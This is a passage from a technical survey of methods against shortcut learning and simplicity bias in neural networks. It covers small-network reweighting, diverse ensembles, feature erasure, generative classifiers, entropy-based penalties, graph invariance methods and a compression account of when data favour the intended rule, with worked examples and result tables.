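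The fix mostly prevented harm. When the shortcut was rare or absent, average accuracy was still slightly below that of ordinary training on Colored MNIST, and 1.6 to 10.6 points below it on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The one clear benefit for rare shortcuts was on Colored MNIST with a strong shortcut, where accuracy on conflicting images was 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training.

Kuang and colleagues also added the fix to Just Train Twice. For text, they shuffled words instead of patches. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA and from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments, both well above ordinary training. On MultiNLI it rose from 73.0% to 75.7%, but ordinary training reached 76.4%. Liu and colleagues had found that Just Train Twice beat ordinary training on MultiNLI, but in their experiments ordinary training reached only 67.9%.

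Destroying the intended feature is harder when it and the shortcut depend on the same parts of the input. For example, shuffled words still reveal much of what a sentence is about. When He et al. used a classifier that ignored word order as their biased model, it captured useful information along with the shortcut, and the accuracy of the main model that also ignored word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3% on MultiNLI. Similarly, if the task were to recognise a texture or a type of image damage, shuffling image patches would preserve the intended feature, and the biased network would learn the feature that the main network was meant to use.

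## Limiting simple features by capacity, diversity or erasure

Kuang and colleagues kept their biased network from learning the intended feature by scrambling its input. Another way is to make that network too small to learn the feature. Some methods without a biased network train many models that must differ from one another, and others remove easy features from a single network. Because these methods act on simplicity itself, several can work when the training set has no conflicting examples. But most still need outside information to determine whether the simple feature is the wrong one.

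### A network too small to learn the intended feature

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that a trivial solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, a belief it calls the *too-good-to-be-true prior*. Evolution took millions of years to produce object recognition and engineers worked on it for decades, so a very simple rule that seems to recognize objects deserves suspicion.

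Their method needs only an ordinary labelled training set. It first trains a small network and records the probability p that this network gives to the right label of each image. A large network then trains on the same images, with each image's loss multiplied by a weight:

w = 1 − p

The designer rescales the weights to sum to one within each batch and keeps only the large network. Suppose 30 images in a batch of 100 contain a shortcut, and the small network gives the right label a probability of 0.98 on those images and 0.6 on the others. Before rescaling, the 30 images have a total weight of 0.6 and the other 70 have 28, so the images with the shortcut get about 2% of the batch's weight instead of 30%.

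Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They added a shortcut to a random 30% of the training images in each class. The shortcut was either a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint pattern of noise that was different for each class. No training image had the other class's shortcut, but the large network could learn the objects from the 70% of images without a shortcut. The small network had one convolutional layer with four filters and no nonlinearity, followed by a classification layer, so its scores were linear functions of the pixels.

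After ordinary training, the large network was very accurate on test images with the right mark and did badly on images with the wrong one. With weights from the small network, its accuracy was similarly high whether the mark was right, wrong or missing, although it was slightly less accurate on images with the right mark than after ordinary training.

To test whether the small network's size mattered, Dagaev and colleagues also computed the image weights with a network as large as the one they wanted to train. These weights helped much less on images with the wrong mark, and they lowered accuracy on the other images below that of ordinary training. A simple classifier using only an image's weight could tell marked from unmarked images with more than 90% accuracy when the weights came from the small network. With weights from the large network, its accuracy was 70%, the same as if it had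 called every image unmarked. The large network had learned the objects as well as the marks, so its confidence no longer indicated a shortcut.

The method helped less when the two classes were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because even the small network had enough capacity to learn some real differences between them. The method therefore assumes that the small network can learn the shortcut but not the intended feature. It would fail, for example, if the task were to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, because the small network could learn the intended feature too. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees a suitable network.

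They also propose using the small network as a warning signal, because a shortcut may be present if it does nearly as well as the large one. On a version of Colored MNIST, a linear classifier scored 97.0% and a ResNet-56 scored 99.9%, but the ResNet's accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. When trained on ordinary digits instead, the two models scored 90.8% and 99.6%. The gap of about three points on Colored MNIST is therefore suspicious only if one already expects a gap of about nine, and on an unfamiliar task a small gap may just mean that the task is easy.

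### Many models that fit the data differently

When the shortcut matches the label in every training image, it fits the labels as well as the intended feature does. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a collection of models that fit the labels in different ways and leave the choice between them to a later step.

A shared network can first turn each image into a list of features h, and each of n small classifiers then makes its own prediction. Let gᵢ(h) be the score that classifier i gives to its top class. Its gradient ∇gᵢ(h) describes how that score would change with each feature. The alignment of two classifiers at h is the dot product of their gradients:

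δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Training minimises the classifiers' ordinary losses Rᵢ plus a penalty on alignment, added up over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples hₖ:

Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ δᵢⱼ(hₖ)

The setting λ controls how strongly the models repel one another. The result is n models, all of which should fit the training data.

If the only inputs are shape and background and the scores are linear, each gradient is a pair of weights. Two models that use only the background both have the gradient (0, 1), so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one of them used only shape, its gradient would be (1, 0) and the dot product would be 0. The penalty matters most away from the training data. All the models give the right answers at the training points, but a model's score at a nearby point also depends on its gradient, so models with different gradients disagree more as inputs move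 away from those points.

A dot product can also be negative, so the penalty doesn't necessarily give each model its own feature. If shape and background always agree in training, a model with weights (2, −1) and another with weights (−1, 2) both fit every label, and their dot product is −4. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that a model may mix reliable and unreliable features, and that several models may each learn part of the solution. Their method doesn't guarantee that any model in the collection will be robust.

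They tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, any one of the four images was enough to predict the binary label perfectly. The table shows the best accuracy of any model in the collection when only one image is informative. The first row gives an upper bound, which is the accuracy of models trained with only that image informative.

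| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one predictive image | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 models with the alignment penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the alignment penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
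| 96 models with the alignment penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The ordinary models used only the digit, whatever their random starting weights. Spectral decoupling, which evens out the margins, did not change this, presumably because a model can give every example the same margin using the digit alone. With the alignment penalty, some models learned each of the other images, and larger collections of models did better on the two hardest images. More models still relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two images.

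The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. On Nam and colleagues' photographs of actions in unusual places, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Spectral decoupling, a simpler penalty, reached 67.0%, so the alignment penalty had no clear advantage over it. The PACS dataset contains drawings, paintings and photographs, and its test images come from a style missing in training. The best model's average accuracy on PACS rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

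Teney and colleagues chose the "best" model using test labels, so these figures assume perfect selection. To check that the choice was not just luck, they tested the models that did best on PACS paintings on another dataset. There, the area under the curve was 79.7 for the model from the diverse collection and 74.6 for the one from the ordinary collection.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

If a designer has unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used, models can learn to disagree on those examples directly. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces a method called D-BAT that first trains one model, h₁, in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model, h₂, to minimise

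L(h₂, x, y) + α A(h₁, h₂, x̃)

Here L is the usual loss on a labelled example, A is a penalty for agreeing with the first model on an unlabelled example x̃, and α sets the strength of that penalty. For tasks with more than two classes, the method can train a larger collection of models in the same way.

Suppose the first model has learned to tell cows from camels by the background, and the unlabelled images come from the zoo. The first model labels a camel on grass as a cow, so the second model can reduce its penalty by labelling it as a camel. The penalty also pushes the second model to label a cow on grass as a camel, but the many correctly labelled cows on grass in the training set push it the other way. To disagree with the first model without fitting the training set much worse, the second model must therefore do so only when animal and background don't match, and using shape is one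 way to do this. If animal and background match in half of 1,000 zoo photographs, the shape and background rules disagree on about 500.

This works only if the unlabelled data separate the two features. If those images also showed every cow on grass and every camel on sand, the shape and background rules would give the same predictions, and the penalty could only push the models to differ in some other way. The second model also isn't necessarily better because it disagrees with the first. If the first model had learned shape, the same procedure would favour a second model that used the background.

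*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes DivDis, a method that both finds several models and chooses between them. It first uses labelled training data and unlabelled data from the target setting to find several ways of fitting the training labels, then uses a few labels from the target setting to choose between them. The paper reports much better performance than earlier methods when the training data leave it very unclear which feature is the intended one.

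Concept extrapolation similarly uses unlabelled data to look for different interpretations of the same labels. In one example, every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. The method's developers claim that it separated expression from colour even though colour was the much simpler feature. They gave no accuracy figure and did not explain the algorithm, so the claim is hard to assess.

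They described an experiment in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so "go right" and "get the coin" fitted the rewards equally well. Ordinary agents learned to go right. The concept-extrapolation agent explored levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving rewards, and identified both possible goals. A person then told it which of two situations deserved the reward. With this one answer, it improved on the success rate of an agent moving right at random by more than four times as much as an ordinary agent did.

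### The information needed to choose

Training a diverse set of models only produces candidates, and the training data can't be used to tell which of them the designer wants. Teney and colleagues point out that the photographs of actions could equally be used to train a model to recognise places. Their suggestions for choosing a model include using a small labelled set from another distribution, using examples that differ only in the intended feature, and having an expert inspect which parts of an image each model uses.

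When candidate models differ sharply, choosing between them takes very little information. Suppose one model classifies cows and camels perfectly by shape and another uses only the background. One correctly labeled camel on grass is enough to identify the shape model as the better one. If 10% of labels in the zoo are wrong, the shape model will match the label on about 90% of the images where the two models disagree, and a majority vote over five such labels will pick it about 99% of the time.

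Detecting small differences takes far more labelled data. With 500 labelled examples, a measured accuracy of about 67% has a standard error of around two points, which is roughly the size of the improvement on the action photographs. A handful of labels could distinguish between the models in the collage experiment, but probably not between 64 models that behave fairly similarly.

### Averaging instead of choosing

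Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, avoid choosing between the candidates by averaging their predictions. They work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model on unlabelled data while the model is in use. The usual method adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal activations, to minimise the entropy of its predictions. This entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the model's class probabilities p, and lowering it makes the predictions more confident.

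Many different adjustments can make a model equally confident. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO, an existing adaptation method, on blurred photographs with five different random seeds. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident model, the one with the lowest entropy, was only 34.6% accurate, so choosing by confidence would have missed a much more accurate model.

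Their own method adapts several copies of the normalisation layers at once, with different optimiser settings, and averages the copies' predictions. It also adds a term to keep the copies different from each other. One version of this term discourages alignment between the copies' input gradients, much as Teney and colleagues' method does, although the formula as printed has a minus sign that would encourage alignment.

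They tested it on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The models adapted to one image at a time. For a vision transformer, the gradient version raised average accuracy from DeYO's 60.6% to 63.1%. Averaging copies without the extra term gave 62.2%, so diversity contributed less than half of the gain. For a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9%, but nearly two thirds of that gain came from fog, where DeYO had been very unstable.

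These results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because corrupting an image doesn't add a cue for the wrong label. Averaging works when the candidates make different mistakes. If most of them rely on the same shortcut, the average will rely on it too.

### Making one model use more of its features

Diversity can also mean that a single model draws on more of what it has already learned. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on images of two digits with correlated colours and examined the 32 units that fed its final layer. Of these, 26 closely followed the colour and only four followed the shape, although shape predicted the label better.

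This repetition matters because a max-margin classifier spreads its weight evenly over equally predictive inputs. If nine units carry colour and one carries shape, colour gets nine times as much weight in total, even when the two are equally predictive. Addepalli and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the units' values cannot be reconstructed from the network's output scores:

‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖

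In this formula, f(x) is the list of unit values, W holds the final layer's weights, and T is a function meant to recover the unit values from the scores. A final layer that used only colour would discard information about shape, so T could not recover it. Repeating colour in more units would add no new information for T to recover.

They tested the penalty on a ten-class task in which each example paired a digit with a photograph. After ordinary training, the model was 51.9% accurate when only the photograph was informative. Retraining the final layer with the penalty raised this to 59.1%, and then adjusting the earlier layers with the final layer held fixed raised it to 68.1%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 99.8%. Unlike the networks that Shah and colleagues tested, this model made some use of the photograph even before the correction, possibly because it had separate networks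 for the digit and the photograph.

The method assumes that the network has already partly learned the intended feature. Accuracy also depends on which layers are trained with the penalty. When Addepalli and colleagues applied it to all the layers straight after ordinary training, accuracy on the photographs reached only 54.1%. They suggest that the network could satisfy the penalty by learning fewer complex features, which would leave less to reconstruct.

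### Erasing what a shallow network can predict

The most direct approach is to remove the easy feature. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) assume that simple features appear in a network's early layers and crowd out complex ones in later layers. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps.

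In the first step, the main network trains normally while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer. The auxiliary network's errors do not affect the main network, so it can only use features that are already there. In the second step, which comes after every few batches, the auxiliary network is frozen, and the main network's layers below it change until its predictions carry less information about the label. The loss for this step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary network's predictions and equal probabilities for all n classes:

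L = −(1/n) Σ log ŷ

Here ŷ is the auxiliary network's probability for each class. With two classes, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a loss of 1.97, while equal probabilities give the minimum of 0.69. The target is equal probabilities because a layer that made the auxiliary network confidently wrong would still contain the feature, with its meaning reversed.

The method takes ordinary labelled data and returns a single network. Its settings include the auxiliary network's position and depth, and how often and how strongly to erase features. A deeper auxiliary network, or one attached to a later layer, can find and erase more complex features. Tiwari and Shenoy choose all these settings by accuracy on a validation set.

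They tested the sieve on coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, and on digits paired with photographs of cars and trucks. Both features in each dataset predicted the label perfectly in training. To make the method favour the feature they wanted, they chose its settings using validation images where the other feature was random. The table gives accuracy (50% for guessing) on test images where only the harder or only the easier feature was informative.

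| Dataset | Training | Harder feature | Easier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Ordinary | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| Coloured digits | Sieve, settings chosen for digit | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits | Sieve, settings chosen for colour | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Digits and photographs | Ordinary | 58.1% | 100% |
| Digits and photographs | Sieve, settings chosen for photograph | 62.4% | 48.9% |
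| Digits and photographs | Sieve, settings chosen for digit | 47.2% | 99.8% |

On the coloured digits, the sieve made the network switch almost completely from colour to shape. On the data with digits and photographs, it erased the digit, but accuracy on photographs rose by only about four points. The resulting accuracy was far below the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues' networks reached when trained on the photographs alone, so removing an easy feature does not ensure that the network learns the harder one well.

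If the digit had been the intended feature, the same settings would have reduced accuracy from 100% to about 49% with little benefit. Tiwari and Shenoy accept that the simple feature may be the best one, and their search includes the option of erasing nothing. This option protects the user only if the validation data separate the two features.

The sieve also did well on photographs. In each pair below, the first figure is for ordinary training.

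- On Nam and colleagues' action photographs, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 72.1% with settings chosen on a fifth of the test images, and from 35.3% to 65.8% with settings chosen on held-out training images.
- On CelebA, accuracy with the groups weighted equally rose from 70.3% to 89.0%.
- On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks misclassify, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%.

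Some of these gains would probably shrink against a stronger baseline. The scores for ordinary training on the action photographs (51.9%) and CelebA (70.3%) match those in Nam and colleagues' earlier paper. Teney and colleagues reached 62.0% on the action photographs with ordinary training on top of a larger pretrained network. On CelebA, choosing the settings also required group labels for the validation set.

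The ImageNet-A result is stronger evidence that erasure can help without examples of the later change. The validation images had no conflicting examples. Accuracy on them also rose, from 90.8% to 97.8%, so the simple features were apparently not the best ones even for data like the training set.

### Modelling the whole input

All the methods above correct a *discriminative* classifier, which learns the probability of a label given the input and can ignore any information that isn't needed to predict the label. A *generative* classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, then picks the label that makes the input most likely. It must model the whole input, so it can't stop learning once an easy feature separates the classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak claimed in 2025 that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but their evidence came mostly from images.

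A model that accounts for every feature can still fail to give the intended one priority. In the noisy version of the cows and camels example, shape matches the label 90% of the time and the background matches it 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, an accurate generative classifier would treat shape as evidence with odds of 9 to 1 and the background as evidence with odds of 19 to 1, so it would follow the background when the two disagree.

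In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared a generative and a discriminative network on artificial data with one intended feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and some noise. The networks were nearly the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and were trained in the same way. The generative network had consistently lower worst-group accuracy, and more data did not fully fix this. A similar comparison between two transformers gave the same result.

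Adding more noise inputs reduced the generative network's performance almost to chance, but the discriminative network's only slightly. A classifier at chance is not using the shortcut either, so the generative network probably did badly partly because so many irrelevant inputs were hard to model.

For text, Kasa and colleagues used a language model to rewrite film reviews in either Shakespearean style or Generation Z slang, and made the style correlate with whether the review was positive. With a 90% correlation, a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and a discriminative one built on BERT both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. On the worst group, BERT scored about 27% and GPT-2 close to zero. But the two models also differ in other ways, including architecture and pretraining, so the gap may not come only from one classifier being generative and the other discriminative.

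A cleaner comparison on CivilComments used GPT-2 in two ways. The generative version placed the label before the comment and measured how likely the comment was under each label. The "pseudo-generative" version placed the label after the comment and predicted it in one step, like a discriminative classifier, though it was still trained to model the whole text. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three columns are for models trained from scratch.

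| Model | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M parameters | 120.4M parameters | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The pseudo-generative version beat the generative one at every size, which suggests that the problem is comparing the likelihood of whole comments, not learning to model text. It also beat BERT at the two middle sizes, but not with pretrained models. Kasa and colleagues trained each text model with one random seed, so differences of a few points may not be reliable. They conclude only that generative classifiers are not automatically safe from shortcuts, and leave open whether such classifiers do better on images.

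## When the intended feature predicts better: fit against complexity as data grow

A designer who cannot tell which feature is easier to learn may still have reason to think one predicts better. In the cows and camels example, shape matches every label, while the background matches only 95% of them. Several methods rely on this kind of gap, called the predictive inequality, to separate the two features. But the gap helps only if there is enough training data to make the better rule worth learning, and the amount needed depends on the rule's complexity.

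### The inequality in bits

Researchers usually state the inequality in terms of *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be "cow" or "camel" has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between a feature Z and the label Y is the uncertainty about the label that the feature removes:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. With Z_c for the intended feature and Z_s for the shortcut, the predictive inequality is

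I(Z_c; Y) > I(Z_s; Y)

Shape leaves no uncertainty about the animal, so it carries one bit. The background leaves about 0.29 bits, so it carries about 0.71.

Whether the inequality is plausible depends on where the labels come from. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) describes two cases. An intended feature is *fully informative* if the shortcut adds no information about the label once the intended feature is known, and *partially informative* if the shortcut still adds some. A fully informative feature always predicts at least as well as the shortcut, because it already provides all the information the shortcut has about the label, though the two can tie. A partially informative feature may predict better or worse than the shortcut, and noisy labels are one reason it may do worse.

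Even when the inequality holds, training may not produce a network that uses the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely on a more available feature that predicts less well.

### Penalising variation within a class

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, build on invariant risk minimisation. That method trains on data from several sources, or domains, and looks for a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every domain. It can't remove the background if cows stand on grass equally often in every training domain, because the background then looks as stable as the shape. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add an assumption that distinguishes the two:

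H(Z_c | Y) < H(Z_s | Y)

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the intended feature varies less within a class than the shortcut does. This implies the predictive inequality if the two features have the same total entropy, but not in general. Suppose the shape feature also records which of four equally common poses the animal is in. It still identifies the animal perfectly, so the predictive inequality holds. But its entropy within each class is now two bits, compared with 0.29 for the background, so the assumption fails.

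Their method minimises

Σᵢ [ Rᵢ + α (dRᵢ/dt)² ] + β H(Z | Y)

Rᵢ is the average loss in domain i, and t is a factor that multiplies the classifier's scores. If changing t slightly from 1 would change the loss in some domain, the classifier is not the best one for that domain, and the term with α penalises it. The last term is the new one. To estimate it, they use the identity

H(Z | Y) = H(Z) + H(Y | Z) − H(Y)

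The entropy of the labels, H(Y), is fixed, so the penalty favours a compact representation (low H(Z)) that predicts the label well (low H(Y | Z)).

Their proof assumes that the learned representation is a mixture, Z = aZ_c + bZ_s, that the two features are independent within each class, and that all three quantities have a variance of one there. It follows that a² + b² = 1 and

H(Z | Y) ≥ H(Z_c | Y) + b² [ H(Z_s | Y) − H(Z_c | Y) ]

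Under their assumption the bracket is positive, so any share of the shortcut raises the entropy, and the minimum is at b = 0. If the shortcut varied less within a class than the intended feature, the same argument would show that the pure shortcut minimizes the entropy. The theorem also requires an upper bound on the entropy that exactly equals H(Z_c | Y), and a designer would not normally know that value.

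The table gives test accuracy for four methods. The method in the third column adds a penalty on H(Z) alone, as in earlier work. The linear tasks are artificial datasets with six training domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | With penalty on H(Z) | With conditional-entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
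| Linear task LNU-3 | 67% | 86% | 81% | 84% |
| Linear task LNU-3S | 64% | 86% | 81% | 90% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 17.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain on the ten-class digits to digit and colour being independent within each class. But the two-class version is built to have the same independence, and every method did much worse than guessing on it. One difference that could explain both results is which feature better predicts the label. The digit is the label in the ten-class data, but in the two-class data it matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches it 85% of the time on average across the two training sets. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, where colour is still the better predictor, so the selection would tend to favour a model that uses colour.

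The linear tasks provide little evidence about which method is best, because scores varied by 17 to 20 points between runs. With three domains instead of six, all the methods scored 51% or 52%.

### Which feature has the stronger link?

Researchers have examined the inequality more closely in graph classification. A graph is a network of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The intended feature might be a small group of atoms that gives the molecule a certain property, and the shortcut might be the larger scaffold that such groups are usually attached to in the training data.

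An earlier method called CIGA looks for the part of each graph that graphs of the same class have most in common. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, describe a version that imposes the predictive inequality as an explicit constraint. If Ĝ_c is the part that the method selects and Ĝ_s is the rest of the graph, the constraint is

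I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y)

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) explain why some assumption of this kind is necessary in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* Each of their artificial graphs consists of an intended piece and a shortcut piece. Suppose the intended piece disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs from each of two sources, while the shortcut disagrees in 10% of graphs from one source and 30% from the other. Anyone who knows each graph's source can see that the shortcut is unstable. But if we mix equal numbers of graphs from the two sources without recording the sources, each piece disagrees with the label in 20% of graphs. Swapping the pieces would then leave the data looking the same, so a learner that picked the intended piece here would pick the shortcut if the roles were reversed.

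Chen and colleagues respond by assuming that one of the two pieces is more strongly linked to the label than the other. They classify CIGA as a method for cases where the intended piece has the stronger link, and DisC as a method for cases where the shortcut does. Their own method, GALA, is meant to handle both. It first trains an ordinary model and separates the training graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the piece that graphs of the same class share across the two sets.

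However, a difference in strength alone doesn't identify the intended piece. If one piece disagrees with the label in 20% of the mixed graphs and the other in 10%, either could be the intended one. A learner that finds the intended piece whether it is the stronger or the weaker one must use other information, such as the piece's size, which Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes is known.

The table gives accuracy on test graphs with three classes. Each column heading shows how strongly the intended piece is linked to the label, then how strongly the shortcut is.

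| Method | 0.8 against 0.6 | 0.8 against 0.7 | 0.8 against 0.9 | 0.7 against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, plain network | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| Ordinary training, network that selects a subgraph | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

CIGA's accuracy dropped sharply when the shortcut had the stronger link, as Chen and colleagues expected. More surprisingly, CIGA barely helped when the intended piece had the stronger link, since ordinary training with the same kind of subgraph-selecting network came within 0.2 points of it. Perhaps ordinary training already favours the better predictor when neither piece is much easier to learn, leaving little for a method based on the inequality to correct. DisC did badly even when the shortcut had the stronger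 link, the case it was meant for. Chen and colleagues think it destroys too much of what the network has learned.

Halder and colleagues argue that CIGA's constraint can do harm. When the actual shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does, the method can satisfy the constraint by moving part of the shortcut into the piece of the graph that it treats as intended. Their alternative, RIG, drops the constraint. It still rewards information about the label in that piece, but rewards such information in the rest of the graph only if both pieces share it. In their tests with a stronger shortcut, RIG scored 77.8% and 65.6%, against 76.5% and 64.4% for GALA and 49.2% and 38.6% for the constrained version of CIGA. The differences between RIG and GALA are smaller than the variation between runs. RIG also uses GALA's way of splitting the training graphs, so its large lead over CIGA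 can't be attributed to dropping the constraint.

### The price of a better-fitting rule

None of these inequalities includes the size of the training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds it by treating learning as data compression. A sender can transmit the labels of N training images to someone who already has the images by sending a rule for predicting the labels, then whatever the recipient needs to correct its predictions. Describing the rule p takes L(p) bits. Each label then takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits, which is close to zero when the rule gives the right label a probability near 1.

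Some of the cost per label comes from randomness that no rule can remove. It is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule is best. Let d(p) be the average number of extra bits per label from using p instead of the true probabilities (this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best rule is then the one that minimises

L(p) + N · d(p)

The *model cost*, L(p), is a one-off payment, while the *excess data cost*, d(p), recurs with every example. Suppose rule 1 is simpler and rule 2 fits better. Their totals are equal when

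L₁ + N d₁ = L₂ + N d₂

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

The simpler rule scores better overall until the number of examples passes this threshold, after which the better-fitting rule does. The numerator is the gap in complexity and the denominator is the gap in predictive power. If rule 2 is the intended one, the predictive inequality makes the denominator positive, so enough data will favour rule 2.

A model may also learn a rule more complex than the intended one. Suppose that the cow and camel photographs come from several photographers, that each photographer's camera leaves a faint mark, and that each photographer tended to photograph certain animals in certain places. A model could use the mark to identify the photographer and combine this with the scenery to predict the label. If some labels are hard to predict from shape, this rule might fit the training data better than shape does, but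 it would fail on photographs from anyone else. Marty and colleagues call this the Bayes-optimal model because it uses every available clue, including clues about an example's source.

Let the shortcut cost 100 bits to describe and 0.30 extra bits per example, the intended rule 600 bits and 0.05, and the source-reading rule 2,600 bits and nothing extra (these numbers are invented). The intended rule overtakes the shortcut at

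N = (600 − 100) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 2,000

and the source-reading rule overtakes the intended one at

N = (2,600 − 600) / (0.05 − 0) = 40,000

The table gives each rule's total cost in bits.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Source-reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 625 | 2,600 |
| 2,000 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 2,600 |
| 40,000 | 12,100 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
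| 100,000 | 30,100 | 5,600 | 2,600 |

### Too little data and too much

Between 2,000 and 40,000 examples, a learner that minimises total description length picks the intended rule. With fewer than 2,000, it picks the shortcut, because the intended rule's better fit doesn't save enough bits to offset the extra 500 needed to describe it. More data would help, as would anything that weakens the learner's preference for simple rules. More varied training sources would also help, because they make the shortcut less predictive, so the learner switches to the intended rule with fewer examples.

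With more than 40,000 examples, the preference for simplicity is too weak to stop the model from learning the source-reading rule. In this range, adding data does not improve robustness, and weakening the preference for simplicity makes the problem worse. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can even make a model more robust, because with fewer examples the complex rule's better fit does not outweigh its added complexity.

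The same correction can therefore help or harm, depending on the amount of data. Suppose a training method crudely weakens simplicity bias by halving the description length of every rule. The learner then picks the intended rule with 1,000–20,000 examples, rather than 2,000–40,000. This helps a designer with 1,500 examples, because the learner would otherwise pick the shortcut. With 10,000 examples, the learner picks the intended rule either way, but with 30,000 the change does harm because the learner switches from the intended rule to the source-reading one.

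There may also be no amount of data at which the learner picks the intended rule. If that rule took 2,200 bits to describe instead of 600, it would overtake the shortcut only at 8,400 examples, but the source-reading rule would already have overtaken the intended rule at 8,000. The learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the source-reading rule at about 8,300 examples.

Pretraining can also shift these limits. A pretrained model has already learned much about the structure of its inputs, so Marty and colleagues expect it to need fewer bits for a complex rule during fine-tuning and to adopt one with less data. This could help the model learn the intended rule sooner, but it could also help it learn the source-reading rule sooner.

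### A test with digits, colours and watermarks

To test whether real networks switch rules where the theory predicts, Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST from a larger set of handwritten digits. The task is to classify digits as below 5 or not. Each image comes from one of two sources. In one, red goes with high digits and green with low ones, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some versions of the dataset also have a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the image's source.

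They set up two contests:

- In the contest between colour and digit, three quarters of the images come from one source, so colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit always predicts it, and there are no watermarks.
- In the contest between digit and watermark, the two sources are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The digit matches the label 85% of the time because of random label errors. The watermark reveals the source, and with it what the colour means, so the two together predict every label. To use this, a network has to memorise 100 patterns, 50 from each source.

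Estimating model cost is the difficult part. Marty and colleagues use *prequential coding*, in which a network trains on the examples sent so far and then predicts the next block. The model cost is the network's total loss on these new blocks minus the fully trained network's loss on the same blocks. For example, if a network's average loss on four successive blocks of 100 examples is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, and the final network's loss is 0.1, the cost is 90 + 50 + 20 + 0 = 160 bits. A rule is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples. To measure one feature at a time, they shuffle the others so that the network can't learn from them.

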